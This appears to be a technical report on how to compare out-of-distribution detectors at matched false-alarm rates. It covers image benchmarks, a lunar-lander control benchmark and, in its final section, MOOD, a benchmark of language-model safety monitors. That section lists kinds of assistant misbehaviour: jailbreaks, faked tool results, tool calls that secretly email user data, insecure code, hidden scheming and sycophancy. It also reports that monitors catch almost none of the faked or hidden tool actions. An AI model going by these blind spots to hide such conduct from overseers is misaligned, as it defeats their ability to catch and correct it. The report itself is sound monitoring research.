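Suppose a monitor flags 80 of 1,000 in-distribution inputs and 350 of 500 OOD inputs. Its false-alarm rate is 8% and its detection rate is 70%. The developers of a rival detector report 45% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate, which makes the monitor look 25 points better. To match the monitor's false-alarm rate, researchers set the rival's threshold between its 80th and 81st highest in-distribution scores. At 8% false alarms, the rival detects 74% of OOD inputs, four points more than the monitor.

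The 8% is an estimate with a standard error of √(0.08 × 0.92 / 1000), or 0.86 percentage points, and a 95% interval from 6.5% to 9.8%. The effect of this uncertainty on the comparison depends on how steep the rival detector's ROC curve is near 8%. If the rival's scores are normally distributed in both groups, the curve through its two known points gives 71% detection at 6.5% false alarms and 77% at 9.8%. The rival's lead could therefore be between one and seven percentage points, before allowing for other errors.

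The rival's threshold also has a sampling error, because researchers set it on the same 1,000 inputs. The two thresholds' errors partly cancel if the detectors tend to flag the same inputs. With 500 OOD inputs, each detection rate has a further standard error of about two points. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the four-point lead has a total standard error of about 3.6 points, so the test doesn't establish which detector is better. It does show that the monitor's apparent lead of 25 points came from its higher false-alarm rate.

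With 10,000 in-distribution inputs, the standard error of the 8% would fall to 0.27 points, but that of the lead would fall only to about 2.9 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty in the lead comes from the OOD inputs, so a more precise comparison would need more of those too.

### Mixing by chance

Users can give a fixed monitor other false-alarm rates by adding a random choice. If they keep one alarm in eight at random, the false-alarm rate falls from 8% to 1% and the detection rate falls from 70% to 8.75%. The rival detects 45% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

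Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*, a paper on weather forecasts, give the general rule. If a random share α of the inputs goes to one setting and the rest to another, the expected rates are

F = αF₁ + (1 − α)F₂

D = αD₁ + (1 − α)D₂

As α increases from 0 to 1, the operating point moves along the straight line between the two settings on the ROC plot. Keeping one alarm in eight mixes the monitor with a detector that flags nothing. Mixing the monitor with a detector that flags everything raises both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. To reach 20% false alarms, users would flag 13% of the accepted inputs at random, which would raise detection to 73.9%.

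The monitor's ROC plot is therefore two straight lines, one from the corner where it flags nothing to its operating point, and one from there to the corner where it flags everything. *FROC* (2024) extends the rule to three classifiers. Choosing among them at random can reach any point in the triangle whose corners are their operating points.

Mixing also solves the problem of tied counts. In the calibration example, applying the 1.5% threshold to a random three eighths of inputs and the 0.7% threshold to the rest gives an expected false-alarm rate of exactly 1%. Researchers can calculate the expected rates from the formulas instead of drawing random numbers, which would add noise.

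A score-based rival can also use mixing. If its ROC curve has a dip, mixing the settings on either side replaces the dip with a straight line. The best curve that mixing can produce is the concave hull, the lowest curve without dips that lies on or above every point of the original. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) describes randomization as a general way to obtain such curves.

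Because of this geometry, one matched comparison can rule out a fixed monitor at every false-alarm rate. A rival with 74% detection at 8% false alarms can reach every point on the straight lines from that operating point to the two corners, and these lines are above the monitor's lines everywhere between the corners. If the rival's 74% and the monitor's 70% were exact, the rival would be better at 1%, 8% and 20%. A monitor that wins the matched comparison may still lose at other rates. Had this one detected 76%, it would have been better at 8%, but the rival would still have been far ahead at 1%.

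Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, objects that straight lines give a false impression of what a yes/no predictor can do, because it has only one operating point. The monitor alone does have only one, but the lines describe the monitor combined with a random choice. Discarding alarms at random is a poor way to reduce them, because an input far outside the boxes is as likely to lose its alarm as one on the border. Enlarging the boxes would remove the borderline alarms first and should keep more than 8.75% detection at 1% false alarms. Researchers should therefore adjust the rival to match the monitor's false-alarm rate where they can, instead of randomly discarding the monitor's alarms to match the rival's.

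### AUROC from one point

Software will calculate an AUROC for a yes/no monitor by treating accept as 0 and reject as 1. Muschelli proves that, when ties count half, the result is the average of the detection rate D and the share of in-distribution inputs accepted, 1 − F:

AUROC = (1 + D − F) / 2

For the monitor in the example, this is (1 + 0.70 − 0.08)/2 = 0.81, which is also the area under its two straight lines. A monitor that flags at random has equal rates and gets 0.5.

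The AUROC depends heavily on how ties are treated, because a yes/no monitor produces so many of them. Given a random OOD input and a random in-distribution input, the monitor flags only the OOD one with a probability of 0.70 × 0.92 = 0.64. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 if no ties count as correct and 0.98 if all of them do. Muschelli found that two commands in Stata, a statistics program, returned 0.604 and 0.364 for the same data, because one counted ties as half and the other as zero. Muschelli recommends stating how ties are treated and discusses the merits of giving them no credit. But with no credit for ties, a monitor that flags a random 30% of both groups would get 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, below the 0.5 expected from chance.

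Even with ties counted as half, a one-point AUROC understates the performance of a monitor that its developers could have adjusted. If the example monitor applies one threshold to a score, and the score has normal distributions of equal spread, the full ROC curve through its operating point has an area of about 0.91. The one-point AUROC is smaller because its straight lines run below that curve.

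The rival's AUROC, computed from its full curve under the normal assumption used above, is about 0.92. That is 11 points above the monitor's 0.81, which comes from a single operating point. If researchers also score the rival from only its operating point at 8% false alarms, it gets (1 + 0.74 − 0.08)/2 = 0.83. The gap shrinks to two points, which is half the difference in detection rate at 8% false alarms.

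## Image and control benchmarks: what AUROC and FPR95 hold fixed

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reviews how researchers measure OOD detectors. Every paper it reviewed reported AUROC. Most papers also report a result at one fixed threshold, often FPR95. Neither metric necessarily shows how detectors compare at a false-alarm rate a user could accept, and FPR95 has two incompatible definitions.

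### The OpenOOD benchmarks

OpenOOD, whose results Novello and colleagues corrected, is the standard set of benchmarks for image classifiers. It dates from 2022, when papers on OOD detection used inconsistent datasets and terms. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, extended it to larger datasets and 40 methods. Each benchmark pairs one in-distribution dataset with several OOD datasets:

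| In-distribution images | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For the CIFAR datasets, near OOD images show objects, as CIFAR images do, while far OOD images show digits, textures or scenes. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 varied classes, which makes similarity of content hard to judge, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them.

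Many detectors have settings to tune, and earlier papers often tuned them on the test images, which makes results look too good. OpenOOD v1.5 uses separate validation images. For CIFAR-10, these are 1,000 of the 10,000 official test photographs and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet photographs from 20 categories that don't appear in the OOD test sets. Some methods also train on OOD images, which must also come from categories outside the test sets. In the first version of OpenOOD, the training and test categories for OOD images overlapped, so these methods could learn to recognise the test categories directly.

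The software tries various settings for a detector and keeps those with the highest AUROC on the validation images. The main results are also AUROCs, averaged over the near and the far datasets. A detector tuned this way may not have the best settings for a 1% false-alarm rate.

### Why researchers use AUROC

Calculating an AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. Two laboratories that score the same images with the same network get the same AUROC without agreeing on a calibration set or a target rate.

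Unlike precision, the share of alarms that are real, AUROC also doesn't depend on how many OOD images a test set contains. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) adapts OpenOOD to medical images. Its gallbladder surgery benchmark has 427 in-distribution test images and an average of 25,350 images in each of the other datasets. On a dataset of that size, a detector that flags every image has a precision of 98% but an AUROC of 50%, the same as random flagging.

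AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%, weighting each equally. False-alarm rates below 1% therefore get 1% of the weight, and raising detection by 30 points throughout that range adds only 0.003 to the AUROC. Half of the weight falls on false-alarm rates above 50%, where hardly anyone would run a detector.

### Two curves that cross

Take two new detectors, C and D, whose in-distribution scores both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. C's OOD scores have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, and D's have mean 1 and standard deviation 3. All the distributions are normal. With μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the OOD scores,

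AUROC = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

This gives Φ(1.5/√2) = 0.86 for C and Φ(1/√10) = 0.62 for D. By the usual reading, C is a good detector and D a poor one. The detection rates at particular false-alarm rates look different:

| False-alarm rate | Threshold | C detects | D detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 6% | 24% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 20% | 33% |
| 4% | 1.75 | 40% | 40% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 44% | 41% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 59% | 46% |
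| 50% | 0 | 93% | 63% |

The curves cross at a threshold of 1.75, a quarter of a standard deviation above each detector's mean OOD score. At stricter thresholds D detects more, because its OOD scores are widely spread and some are extremely high. The same spread puts 37% of its OOD scores below the average in-distribution score, so D can catch those inputs only by raising very many false alarms.

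D is the better choice for an operator who can tolerate 1% false alarms, but AUROC ranks C higher. D's lead below the crossing point adds only about 0.003 to its AUROC, while C's lead above that point adds about 0.235. The conformal version of AUROC has the same limitation because it also averages over the whole curve.

AUROC and FPR95 disagree in the same way in published results. *GOLD* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors for graphs, such as networks of papers linked by citations. On the Cora citation network, the Energy detector has a higher AUROC than MSP, which scores an input by the classifier's highest softmax value (83.09% against 82.55%). But Energy also has a higher FPR95, where lower is better (65.21% against 62.39%). On Twitch, a social network, ODIN has a higher AUROC than the Mahalanobis detector (58.16% against 55.68%) but a worse FPR95 (93.96% against 90.13%).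 These figures are averages over several OOD sets, so the two detectors' curves need not cross on any one of them. One detector may have gained its AUROC advantage on one set and lost on FPR95 on another.

A detector with a modest AUROC can also detect almost no OOD inputs at a low false-alarm rate. Cai and colleagues generated artificial graphs and tested whether detectors could pick out nodes from classes missing from the training data. On one type of graph, the GPN detector had an AUROC of 61.1%. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution nodes, it also accepted 91.6% of OOD nodes. It therefore detected 8.4% of the OOD nodes, compared with 5% for random flagging. Normally distributed scores with equal spread in both groups and the same AUROC would give a detection rate of about 11%, so the GPN result is not especially unusual.

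A simple density model fitted to the node features reached an AUROC of 79.5% on the same task, so the graphs themselves did not cause the poor result.

### Two metrics called FPR95

FPR95 stands for the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. Its meaning depends on which class a paper calls positive.

The meaning of FPR95 depends on which class is treated as positive. If in-distribution inputs are positive, the threshold is set to accept 95% of them, and FPR95 is the fraction of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts, which is its miss rate at 5% false alarms. If OOD inputs are positive, the threshold is set to flag 95% of them, and FPR95 is the fraction of in-distribution inputs that the detector also flags, which is its false-alarm rate at 95% detection. Lower is better in both cases.

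| Meaning of FPR95 | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Misses at 5% false alarms | 55.8% | 58.5% |
| False alarms at 95% detection | 55.8% | nearly 100% |

C gets the same figure twice because its two score distributions have the same shape. To catch 95% of OOD inputs, D needs a threshold of −3.93, which is below almost every in-distribution score. D therefore looks slightly worse than C on one metric and useless on the other.

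Comparing miss rates at 5% false alarms is a matched comparison in this report's sense. Each detector's threshold is set on in-distribution data alone, so it stays the same for every OOD dataset. For false alarms at 95% detection, the threshold is set on the OOD test images, so it changes with each dataset. Neither measure shows that D is the better detector at 1% false alarms.

Both versions are in common use. Cai and colleagues, and in effect Lee and colleagues, report misses at 5% false alarms. Cai and colleagues also mention that other studies fix the detection rate instead. *OOD-RL-Bench* and Novello and colleagues report false alarms at 95% detection. So do Zhang and colleagues, going by their definition, which treats OOD images as positive. But Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list the first version of OpenOOD among the papers that treat in-distribution images as positive. By these definitions,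 the meaning of FPR95 changed between that version and Zhang and colleagues' version of the benchmark.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod et al.) treats OOD images as positive but describes FPR@95 as the false positive rate when 95% of in-distribution data are correctly classified. By that description, FPR@95 would be 5% for every detector. The published averages range from 12% to 93%, so they must be either the share of OOD images missed at a 5% false-alarm rate or the false-alarm rate when 95% of OOD images are detected. It is unclear from the paper which one is reported.

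*STOOD-X METHODOLOGY* (Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera, 2025) defines FPR@95 without naming the positive class. Its detector uses a rank test to compare an image's distances to its nearest training images with those images' distances to their own neighbours, and takes the p-value as the score. With nine neighbours, its AUROC on ImageNet is 72.3% for near OOD images and 74.8% for far ones, but its FPR@95 is 100% for both. This means that the detector misses every OOD image if ordinary images are the positive class, or flags every ordinary image if OOD images are.

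Ties are a likely cause, because a rank test on so few neighbours can give many images the same extreme p-value. If more than 5% of in-distribution images share the most suspicious score, a detector limited to 5% false alarms cannot flag any images. If more than 5% of OOD images share the least suspicious score, catching 95% of them requires flagging every image. With 18 neighbours, the AUROC rises by only two or three points, while FPR@95 falls to 85% for near images and 76% for far ones.

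OpenOOD has enough images to compare detectors at a stricter false-alarm rate, such as 1%. Its ImageNet-1K benchmark has 45,000 in-distribution test images, so about 450 would score above a threshold set at that rate, and the standard deviation of the true rate would be about 0.05 percentage points. With CIFAR-10's 9,000 images, it would be about 0.1 points. The medical benchmarks are too small for this, with 251, 427 and 181 in-distribution test images, since 1% of 181 is fewer than two images.

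### A lunar lander with faults

*OOD-RL-Bench*, published in July 2026, tests detectors on a control task in which a program trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) lands a simulated spacecraft. An anomaly occurs about a third of the way into each episode. The benchmark compares eight detectors on nine types of anomaly, with 20 episodes for each type.

Three detectors share all the first places. The time-series detector calculates statistics over a moving window of recent readings. The density detector estimates how common a state was in normal flight. PEDM predicts the next state from the current state and action, and its score is the prediction error. The table leaves out two sensor faults that the time-series detector separates almost perfectly.

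| Anomaly | Best detector by AUROC | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0% |
| Sudden shift in readings | Density | 0.997 | 0.6% |
| Exaggerated motion | PEDM | 0.927 | 17.0% |
| Stuck engine control | Density | 0.919 | 50.9% |
| Gradually exaggerated motion | PEDM | 0.869 | 48.7% |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 84.6% |
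| Exaggerated motion, main engine only | PEDM | 0.636 | 87.6% |

The best AUROCs for exaggerated motion and the stuck engine control are nearly equal, but catching 95% of anomalous moments results in three times as many false alarms with the stuck control.

The detector with the highest AUROC also has the fewest false alarms for eight of the nine anomalies. The exception is exaggerated motion that occurs only when the main engine fires. PEDM has an AUROC of 0.636 and an 87.6% false-alarm rate, while the time-series detector has 0.489 and 76.4%. Neither would be of much use at these false-alarm rates. Random scores would give 0.5 and 95%, so the time-series detector has a below-chance AUROC but fewer false alarms than PEDM. The figures are averages over episodes, and the time-series detector may have done well in some and very badly in others.

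AUROC also depends on which in-distribution inputs are used in the comparison. A detector's score may drift upwards during every flight, even without a fault. Comparing moments after a fault with moments before it would then raise the detector's AUROC simply because later moments score higher. The benchmark included a test for this, in which normal flights were treated as if a fault had occurred. One detector, which measures how fast neighbouring trajectories diverge, got an AUROC of 0.812 on these fault-free flights.

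The main results therefore compare each faulty moment with the same moment of a normal flight from the same random seed. This matching lowered the trajectory detector's average AUROC from 0.901 to 0.539, and PEDM's from 0.935 to 0.874.

Even a high AUROC gives little information about when the alarm will go off. PEDM has the best average AUROC, but of the 334 steps that remain after the fault begins, it takes an average of 272 to raise an alarm. The time-series detector takes 49. PEDM's threshold is the highest score seen in validation data, whereas most of the other detectors use a high percentile of their normal scores, so the delays are measured at different false-alarm rates. A lower threshold would make PEDM faster, though the published figures don't show by how much.

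### The area under the threshold curve

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues raise a different objection, that AUROC ignores how far apart the two groups of scores are. They simulated two detectors that separate OOD from in-distribution inputs perfectly, so both have an AUROC of 100%. The first leaves a wide gap between the groups, and the second leaves almost none. A slightly misplaced threshold therefore causes many errors with the second detector but none with the first.

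They propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which requires scores between 0 and 1. It plots the false-alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold t and averages the two areas:

AUTC = ½ ∫₀¹ [Pr(S > t | in-distribution) + Pr(S ≤ t | OOD)] dt

A perfect detector that gives every in-distribution input 0 and every OOD input 1 has an AUTC of 0, and random scores give 0.5. The formula simplifies. The area under the false-alarm curve equals the mean in-distribution score, and the area under the miss curve equals one minus the mean OOD score, so

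AUTC = (1 − (mean OOD score − mean in-distribution score)) / 2

A detector's score on this metric improves only with a larger difference between the two averages. The metric doesn't measure how much the groups overlap, which determines the detection rate at a given false-alarm rate.

The paper demonstrates the metric on two networks trained on CIFAR-10. One uses ODIN, and the other, SNGP, is designed to make less confident predictions as inputs move away from its training data.

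| OOD images | Detector | AUROC | AUTC (lower is better) | Misses at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | ODIN | 99.11% | 33.57% | 4.30% |
| Tiny ImageNet | SNGP | 97.38% | 26.42% | 14.11% |
| LSUN | ODIN | 97.89% | 35.21% | 11.40% |
| LSUN | SNGP | 99.09% | 16.13% | 5.02% |
| SVHN | ODIN | 89.90% | 40.41% | 50.92% |
| SVHN | SNGP | 99.06% | 18.32% | 4.95% |

On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP has a better AUTC than ODIN, although it misses more than three times as many OOD images at the same false-alarm rate. Its AUTC is better because its in-distribution scores average 0.03, compared with 0.45 for ODIN.

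Changing the scale of a detector's scores can improve its AUTC. If a detector gives every in-distribution input 0.4 and every OOD input 0.6, its AUTC is 0.40. Relabelling 0.4 as 0.1 and 0.6 as 0.9 lowers the AUTC to 0.10, but a quantile threshold still flags the same inputs. Robustness depends on the size of the gap relative to how far scores move when the data drift. Stretching the scale enlarges both, so a wide gap on the 0-to-1 scale doesn't prove that a detector is robust.

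Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that the metric is sensitive to such transformations and weights misses and false alarms equally. They also note that it penalises scores meant to be read as probabilities, which should often fall between the extremes of 0 and 1.

Their advice on thresholds is more useful than the metric. Benchmarks usually set a separate threshold for each pair of datasets, whereas a deployed detector has one threshold for all inputs. They recommend setting one threshold using in-distribution data, or OOD images kept out of the final test, and applying it to all OOD datasets. Under this rule, ODIN's miss rate ranges from 4% on Tiny ImageNet to 51% on SVHN. If the threshold is instead chosen for SVHN so that the miss and false-alarm rates are equal, both are 18.5%. That looks much better, but it requires knowing in advance that the OOD images will be house numbers.

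### Rankings that change with the dataset

Zhang and colleagues found that no method led on every benchmark. Among the 20 methods that work on an already trained classifier, KNN has the highest AUROC for near-OOD images with CIFAR-10, at 90.64%. ASH, which simplifies the network's internal values before scoring, ranks sixteenth at 75.27%. With ImageNet-1K, ASH ranks first at 78.17% and KNN ranks fifteenth of 19 at 71.10%.

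These two benchmarks use different networks as well as different images, but the difference in networks doesn't explain the whole change. ImageNet-200 uses the same network design as CIFAR-10, and ASH is slightly ahead of KNN there (82.38% to 81.57%). Network design does have some effect, since on ImageNet-1K ASH performs much worse with transformers, a newer type of network, than with the convolutional network used for the main results.

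The ranking changes further on the medical benchmarks, which cover microscope images of tumours, video frames from gallbladder surgery and brain scans. MDSEns, a Mahalanobis detector that combines distances from many layers of the network, ranks first of 24 methods there, with an average AUROC of 96.14% on near OOD images. In OpenOOD v1.5, its AUROC on near OOD images with ImageNet-1K is 49.67%, no better than chance. ASH, which ranks first on ImageNet-1K, averages 57.57% on the medical images.

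Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the MDSEns result may be misleading. The method responds strongly to differences in equipment and staining. It almost perfectly separates one group of tumour images that differs from the training data in species, scanner and institution, but does much worse on another group that differs only in tumour type. It also learns its layer weights from labelled OOD examples taken from the same datasets as the test images. OpenOOD's rule about separate categories exists to prevent this kind of advantage.

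Detectors that rely on the classifier's confidence do badly on these images because the classifier can be more confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. For example, when the surgical classifier labels a familiar image as a grasper, a type of forceps, its confidence averages 79% across correct and incorrect labels combined. When it gives that label to robotic instruments it has never seen, its confidence averages 94%. Confidence-based methods have an average AUROC of 34% on that dataset, so they usually rate the unfamiliar instruments as more ordinary than the familiar ones, and changing the false-alarm rate does not correct that ranking.

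### Ordinary objects in OOD test sets

A detection rate is meaningful only if the OOD test images are OOD. Researchers usually take these images from public collections, which can contain objects from the classes the classifier was trained on. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports that in some of the usual OOD test sets for ImageNet, more than half of the images show an object from an ImageNet class. It introduces NINCO, a set of 5,879 images checked by hand, as a replacement. Zhang and colleagues include NINCO in OpenOOD v1.5, and for the CIFAR benchmarks they removed 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365.

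The size of the distortion depends on the metric. Suppose that 10% of a supposed OOD set consists of ordinary in-distribution images, and that a detector separates real OOD images from in-distribution ones perfectly. Its measured results should be 100% AUROC and no errors. Instead:

- The AUROC is 95%, because the mislabelled images score above a random in-distribution image only half the time.
- Misses at 5% false alarms are 9.5%, because the detector rightly accepts 95% of the mislabelled images.
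- False alarms at 95% detection are 50%. The real OOD images make up only 90% of the set, so the threshold has to fall until the detector also flags half of the mislabelled ones, and with them half of all ordinary images.

If half of the images labelled out-of-distribution are actually ordinary, a detector that flags them as often as other ordinary images can have a measured detection rate of at most 52.5% at a 5% false-alarm rate.

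Contamination can also change how detectors rank. The mislabelled images may show familiar objects in unusual surroundings, and a detector that flags them gets credit for alarms that would be false in service. Zhang and colleagues also left out some older test sets in which obvious image artifacts made detection trivially easy.

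## Language-model monitors: 1% false alarms on familiar text, 98% on Swahili

In image benchmarks, an alarm on any unfamiliar image counts as correct. Companies that run language models need monitors that flag conversations in which the AI assistant misbehaves, whether or not the conversation is unusual. A monitor trained on known kinds of misbehaviour may miss a new kind that an OOD detector might catch because it is unfamiliar. But the OOD detector may also flag unfamiliar but harmless conversations.

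MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark from May 2026, measures both effects. Here, the detection rate is the share of unsafe conversations that a monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe conversations it flags.

### Training data with known gaps

Commercial monitors learn from such large safety datasets that it is hard to find misbehaviour they have never seen. MOOD's developers therefore assembled a restricted training set, trained their own monitors on it, and tested them on seven kinds of misbehaviour that it leaves out:

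- Jailbreaks: the user disguises a harmful request, for example by encoding it or presenting it as fiction.
- Faked tool results: the assistant reports success after a software tool has returned an error, or calls a tool it doesn't have.
- Hidden tool calls: asked whether 17 is a prime number, the assistant also emails the user's data to someone without mentioning it.
- Insecure code: the assistant writes a program with a security hole.
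- Scheming: the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful goal that it hides from the user.
- Extreme sycophancy: the assistant flatters the user excessively.
- Controlling: the assistant subtly encourages users to harm their own interests.

To check the gaps, the developers had another language model judge whether conversations matched a description of each kind. At least 92.8% of the conversations in each test set matched their description, while at most 7.8% of the training conversations did. The developers attribute most of the training matches to errors by the judging model.

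Every threshold comes from the same 2,160 safe in-distribution conversations. At the main setting, 1% of these conversations (about 22) score above each monitor's threshold, as with the matched thresholds for ATLAS.

### A guard model and two OOD detectors

The guard model is a language model trained on labelled conversations to estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe. The main results use a guard model built from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters.

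The perplexity detector is a language model trained only on safe conversations. It gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability pₜ based on the preceding text. For a conversation of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

A high value means that the text is unlike the safe training conversations.

The Mahalanobis detector uses the guard model's internal values h at the last token of the conversation. With μ and Σ for the mean and covariance of these values over safe training conversations,

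distance = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

The developers add an OOD score to the guard model's score:

combined score = guard score + λ × OOD score

They choose the largest λ that does not reduce detection of familiar misbehaviour at a 1% false-alarm rate, so they need no examples of unfamiliar misbehaviour to choose it. To include both OOD detectors, they average the two normalised scores. They then set a separate threshold for each combined score to give 1% false alarms.

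### Detection at 1% false alarms

| Test set | Guard model | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar misbehaviour | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Faked tool results | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
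| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average without familiar misbehaviour | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages, in the second-to-last row, include familiar misbehaviour. Leaving it out lowers each average by about seven points but does not change their order.

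Adding both OOD detectors raises detection of jailbreaks by 24 points and of scheming by 14. It hardly helps with insecure code or faked tool results, where the guard model does worse than random flagging.

Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, which explains some of this pattern. Flattery makes many tokens unusual, while a false claim about a tool changes only a few, and the rest of the conversation dilutes their effect on the average.

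The Mahalanobis result is probably somewhat optimistic, because it comes from the best of six versions that the developers compared on the same test sets used for the final results. The versions used internal values from either the original language model or the guard model and combined them over tokens in three ways. With the guard model, their average detection ranged from 39.3% to 44.8%, and all six did at least slightly better than the guard model alone.

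The ranking also depends on the underlying language model. With the larger Gemma 2 27B, guard plus Mahalanobis averages 43.0%, and all three together average 40.8%. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, all three together reach 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% for a guard model about 20 times larger.

### A different winner at each false-alarm rate

The developers also report average detection at 0.5% and 2% false alarms:

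| Monitor | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 33.7% | 38.8% | 44.1% |
| Ensemble of five guard models | 34.0% | 37.1% | 42.5% |
| Guard + perplexity | 36.0% | 43.1% | 48.2% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 34.9% | 44.8% | 56.3% |
| All three | 35.5% | 45.7% | 50.2% |

The 1% column repeats the main results. The developers' table of rates gives 43.1% and 44.8% for the last two rows. This is probably a copying error, since each figure belongs to the row above.

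Guard plus perplexity leads at a 0.5% false-alarm rate, all three together lead at 1%, and guard plus Mahalanobis leads at 2%. The ensemble is slightly ahead of the single guard model at 0.5% but behind it at the other rates.

The monitors' ranking at a 0.5% false-alarm rate is fragile, because only about 11 of the 2,160 safe conversations score above each monitor's threshold. Between 0.5% and 1%, the guard model's threshold moves past 11 more safe conversations and its detection rate rises by five points, or about half a point per conversation. The top three monitors at 0.5% are 1.1 points apart, so one or two unusual safe conversations could change their order. The six-point lead at 2% is harder to explain by a few unusual conversations, since about 43 lie above the threshold. However, the developers chose λ for a 1% false-alarm rate, and other values might work better at 0.5% or 2%.

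### A few safe conversations with extreme scores

The developers also tried monitors trained to follow instructions but given no special safety training. They prompted each model to rate how well a conversation complied with a set of written rules, from 0 (extreme violation) to 100 (full compliance). At 1% false alarms, the Gemma 2 9B version detected only 18.2% of unsafe conversations on average, and 50.1% of the familiar kinds.

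The monitor did badly because it occasionally gave a safe conversation a very low rating. Suppose that 30 of the 2,160 safe conversations have ratings of 10 or below. Flagging all ratings up to 10 would give a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, so the threshold has to be lower to meet the 1% limit. The monitor then misses every unsafe conversation rated 10 or more, even if most safe conversations have ratings above 90. This result is fair for an operator who can accept only 1% false alarms, but the same ratings could be useful at a higher false-alarm rate.

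With the other five language models, the ratings detected 0.0% on every test set, including familiar misbehaviour, probably because more than 1% of safe conversations tied for the lowest rating. A second prompt asked the Gemma 2 9B version how uncertain it was. Average detection with this prompt showed a similar jump, from 0% at 0.5% false alarms to 10.3% at 1% and 28.4% at 2%.

Ties between scores can also leave part of the false-alarm allowance unused. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with whole-number scores from 0 to 100. At the 1% setting, it flagged 23 of 3,846 harmless records (0.6%), although the setting allowed 38.

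A yes/no answer is the extreme case, with only two possible scores. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compared Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, with other monitors at 95% detection. Its yes/no version had a false-alarm rate of 100% on all six toxicity benchmarks, because a yes/no monitor that detects less than 95% can reach 95% only by flagging everything. When they used the probability behind the answer as a score, the rate on one hate-speech benchmark fell to 66%. Their own detector's rate there was 3.5%, which is still far lower, but the 100% figure exaggerated the gap.

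### Harmless conversations in Swahili

MOOD's developers also translated safe conversations into Swahili, a language almost absent from the monitors' training set. They kept each Gemma 2 9B monitor's threshold at the value that gave 1% false alarms on the familiar conversations.

| Monitor | Average detection | False alarms on Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard + uncertainty prompt | 41.2% | 1.1% |
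| Guard + perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| All three | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Guard plus Mahalanobis flags 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations. In an ordinary OOD benchmark, that would be an excellent detection rate because the conversations are out-of-distribution, but for an operator looking for misbehaviour, all of these alarms are false.

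A comparison at matched false-alarm rates therefore holds only for the population used to match them. If 5% of harmless conversations in deployment were in Swahili, the false-alarm rate of guard plus Mahalanobis would rise from 1% to 5.9%, while the guard model's would fall slightly.

Even a small share of Swahili could reverse the ranking. Suppose 0.5% of harmless conversations are in Swahili and an operator allows 1% false alarms overall. Swahili conversations would use up about half of guard plus Mahalanobis's allowance, so its threshold would have to rise until the detector flagged only about 0.5% of familiar conversations. Its average detection rate at that threshold is 34.9%, while the guard model could keep its threshold and detect 38.8%. This assumes the stricter threshold still flags nearly all the Swahili conversations, which is likely if their distances are far above it.

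The guard model's 0% false-alarm rate on Swahili could mean that it recognises the conversations as harmless, or that it gives a low score to anything in Swahili. MOOD has no unsafe Swahili conversations, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the Mahalanobis detector's training data lowered its false-alarm rate on Swahili to 7.6% without changing its average detection. Twenty examples can have this large an effect because they increase the variance in the direction that separates Swahili from the other text. If m typical examples of a new group join n existing conversations, the squared distance from the new overall average to the group's average is less than n/m, however far away the group was before. With 20 examples and, say, 20,000 existing conversations, that squared distance is less than 1,000. Ordinary conversations in MOOD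 typically have distances between 50 and 100, or squared distances between 2,500 and 10,000, so being in Swahili now makes a conversation stand out less.

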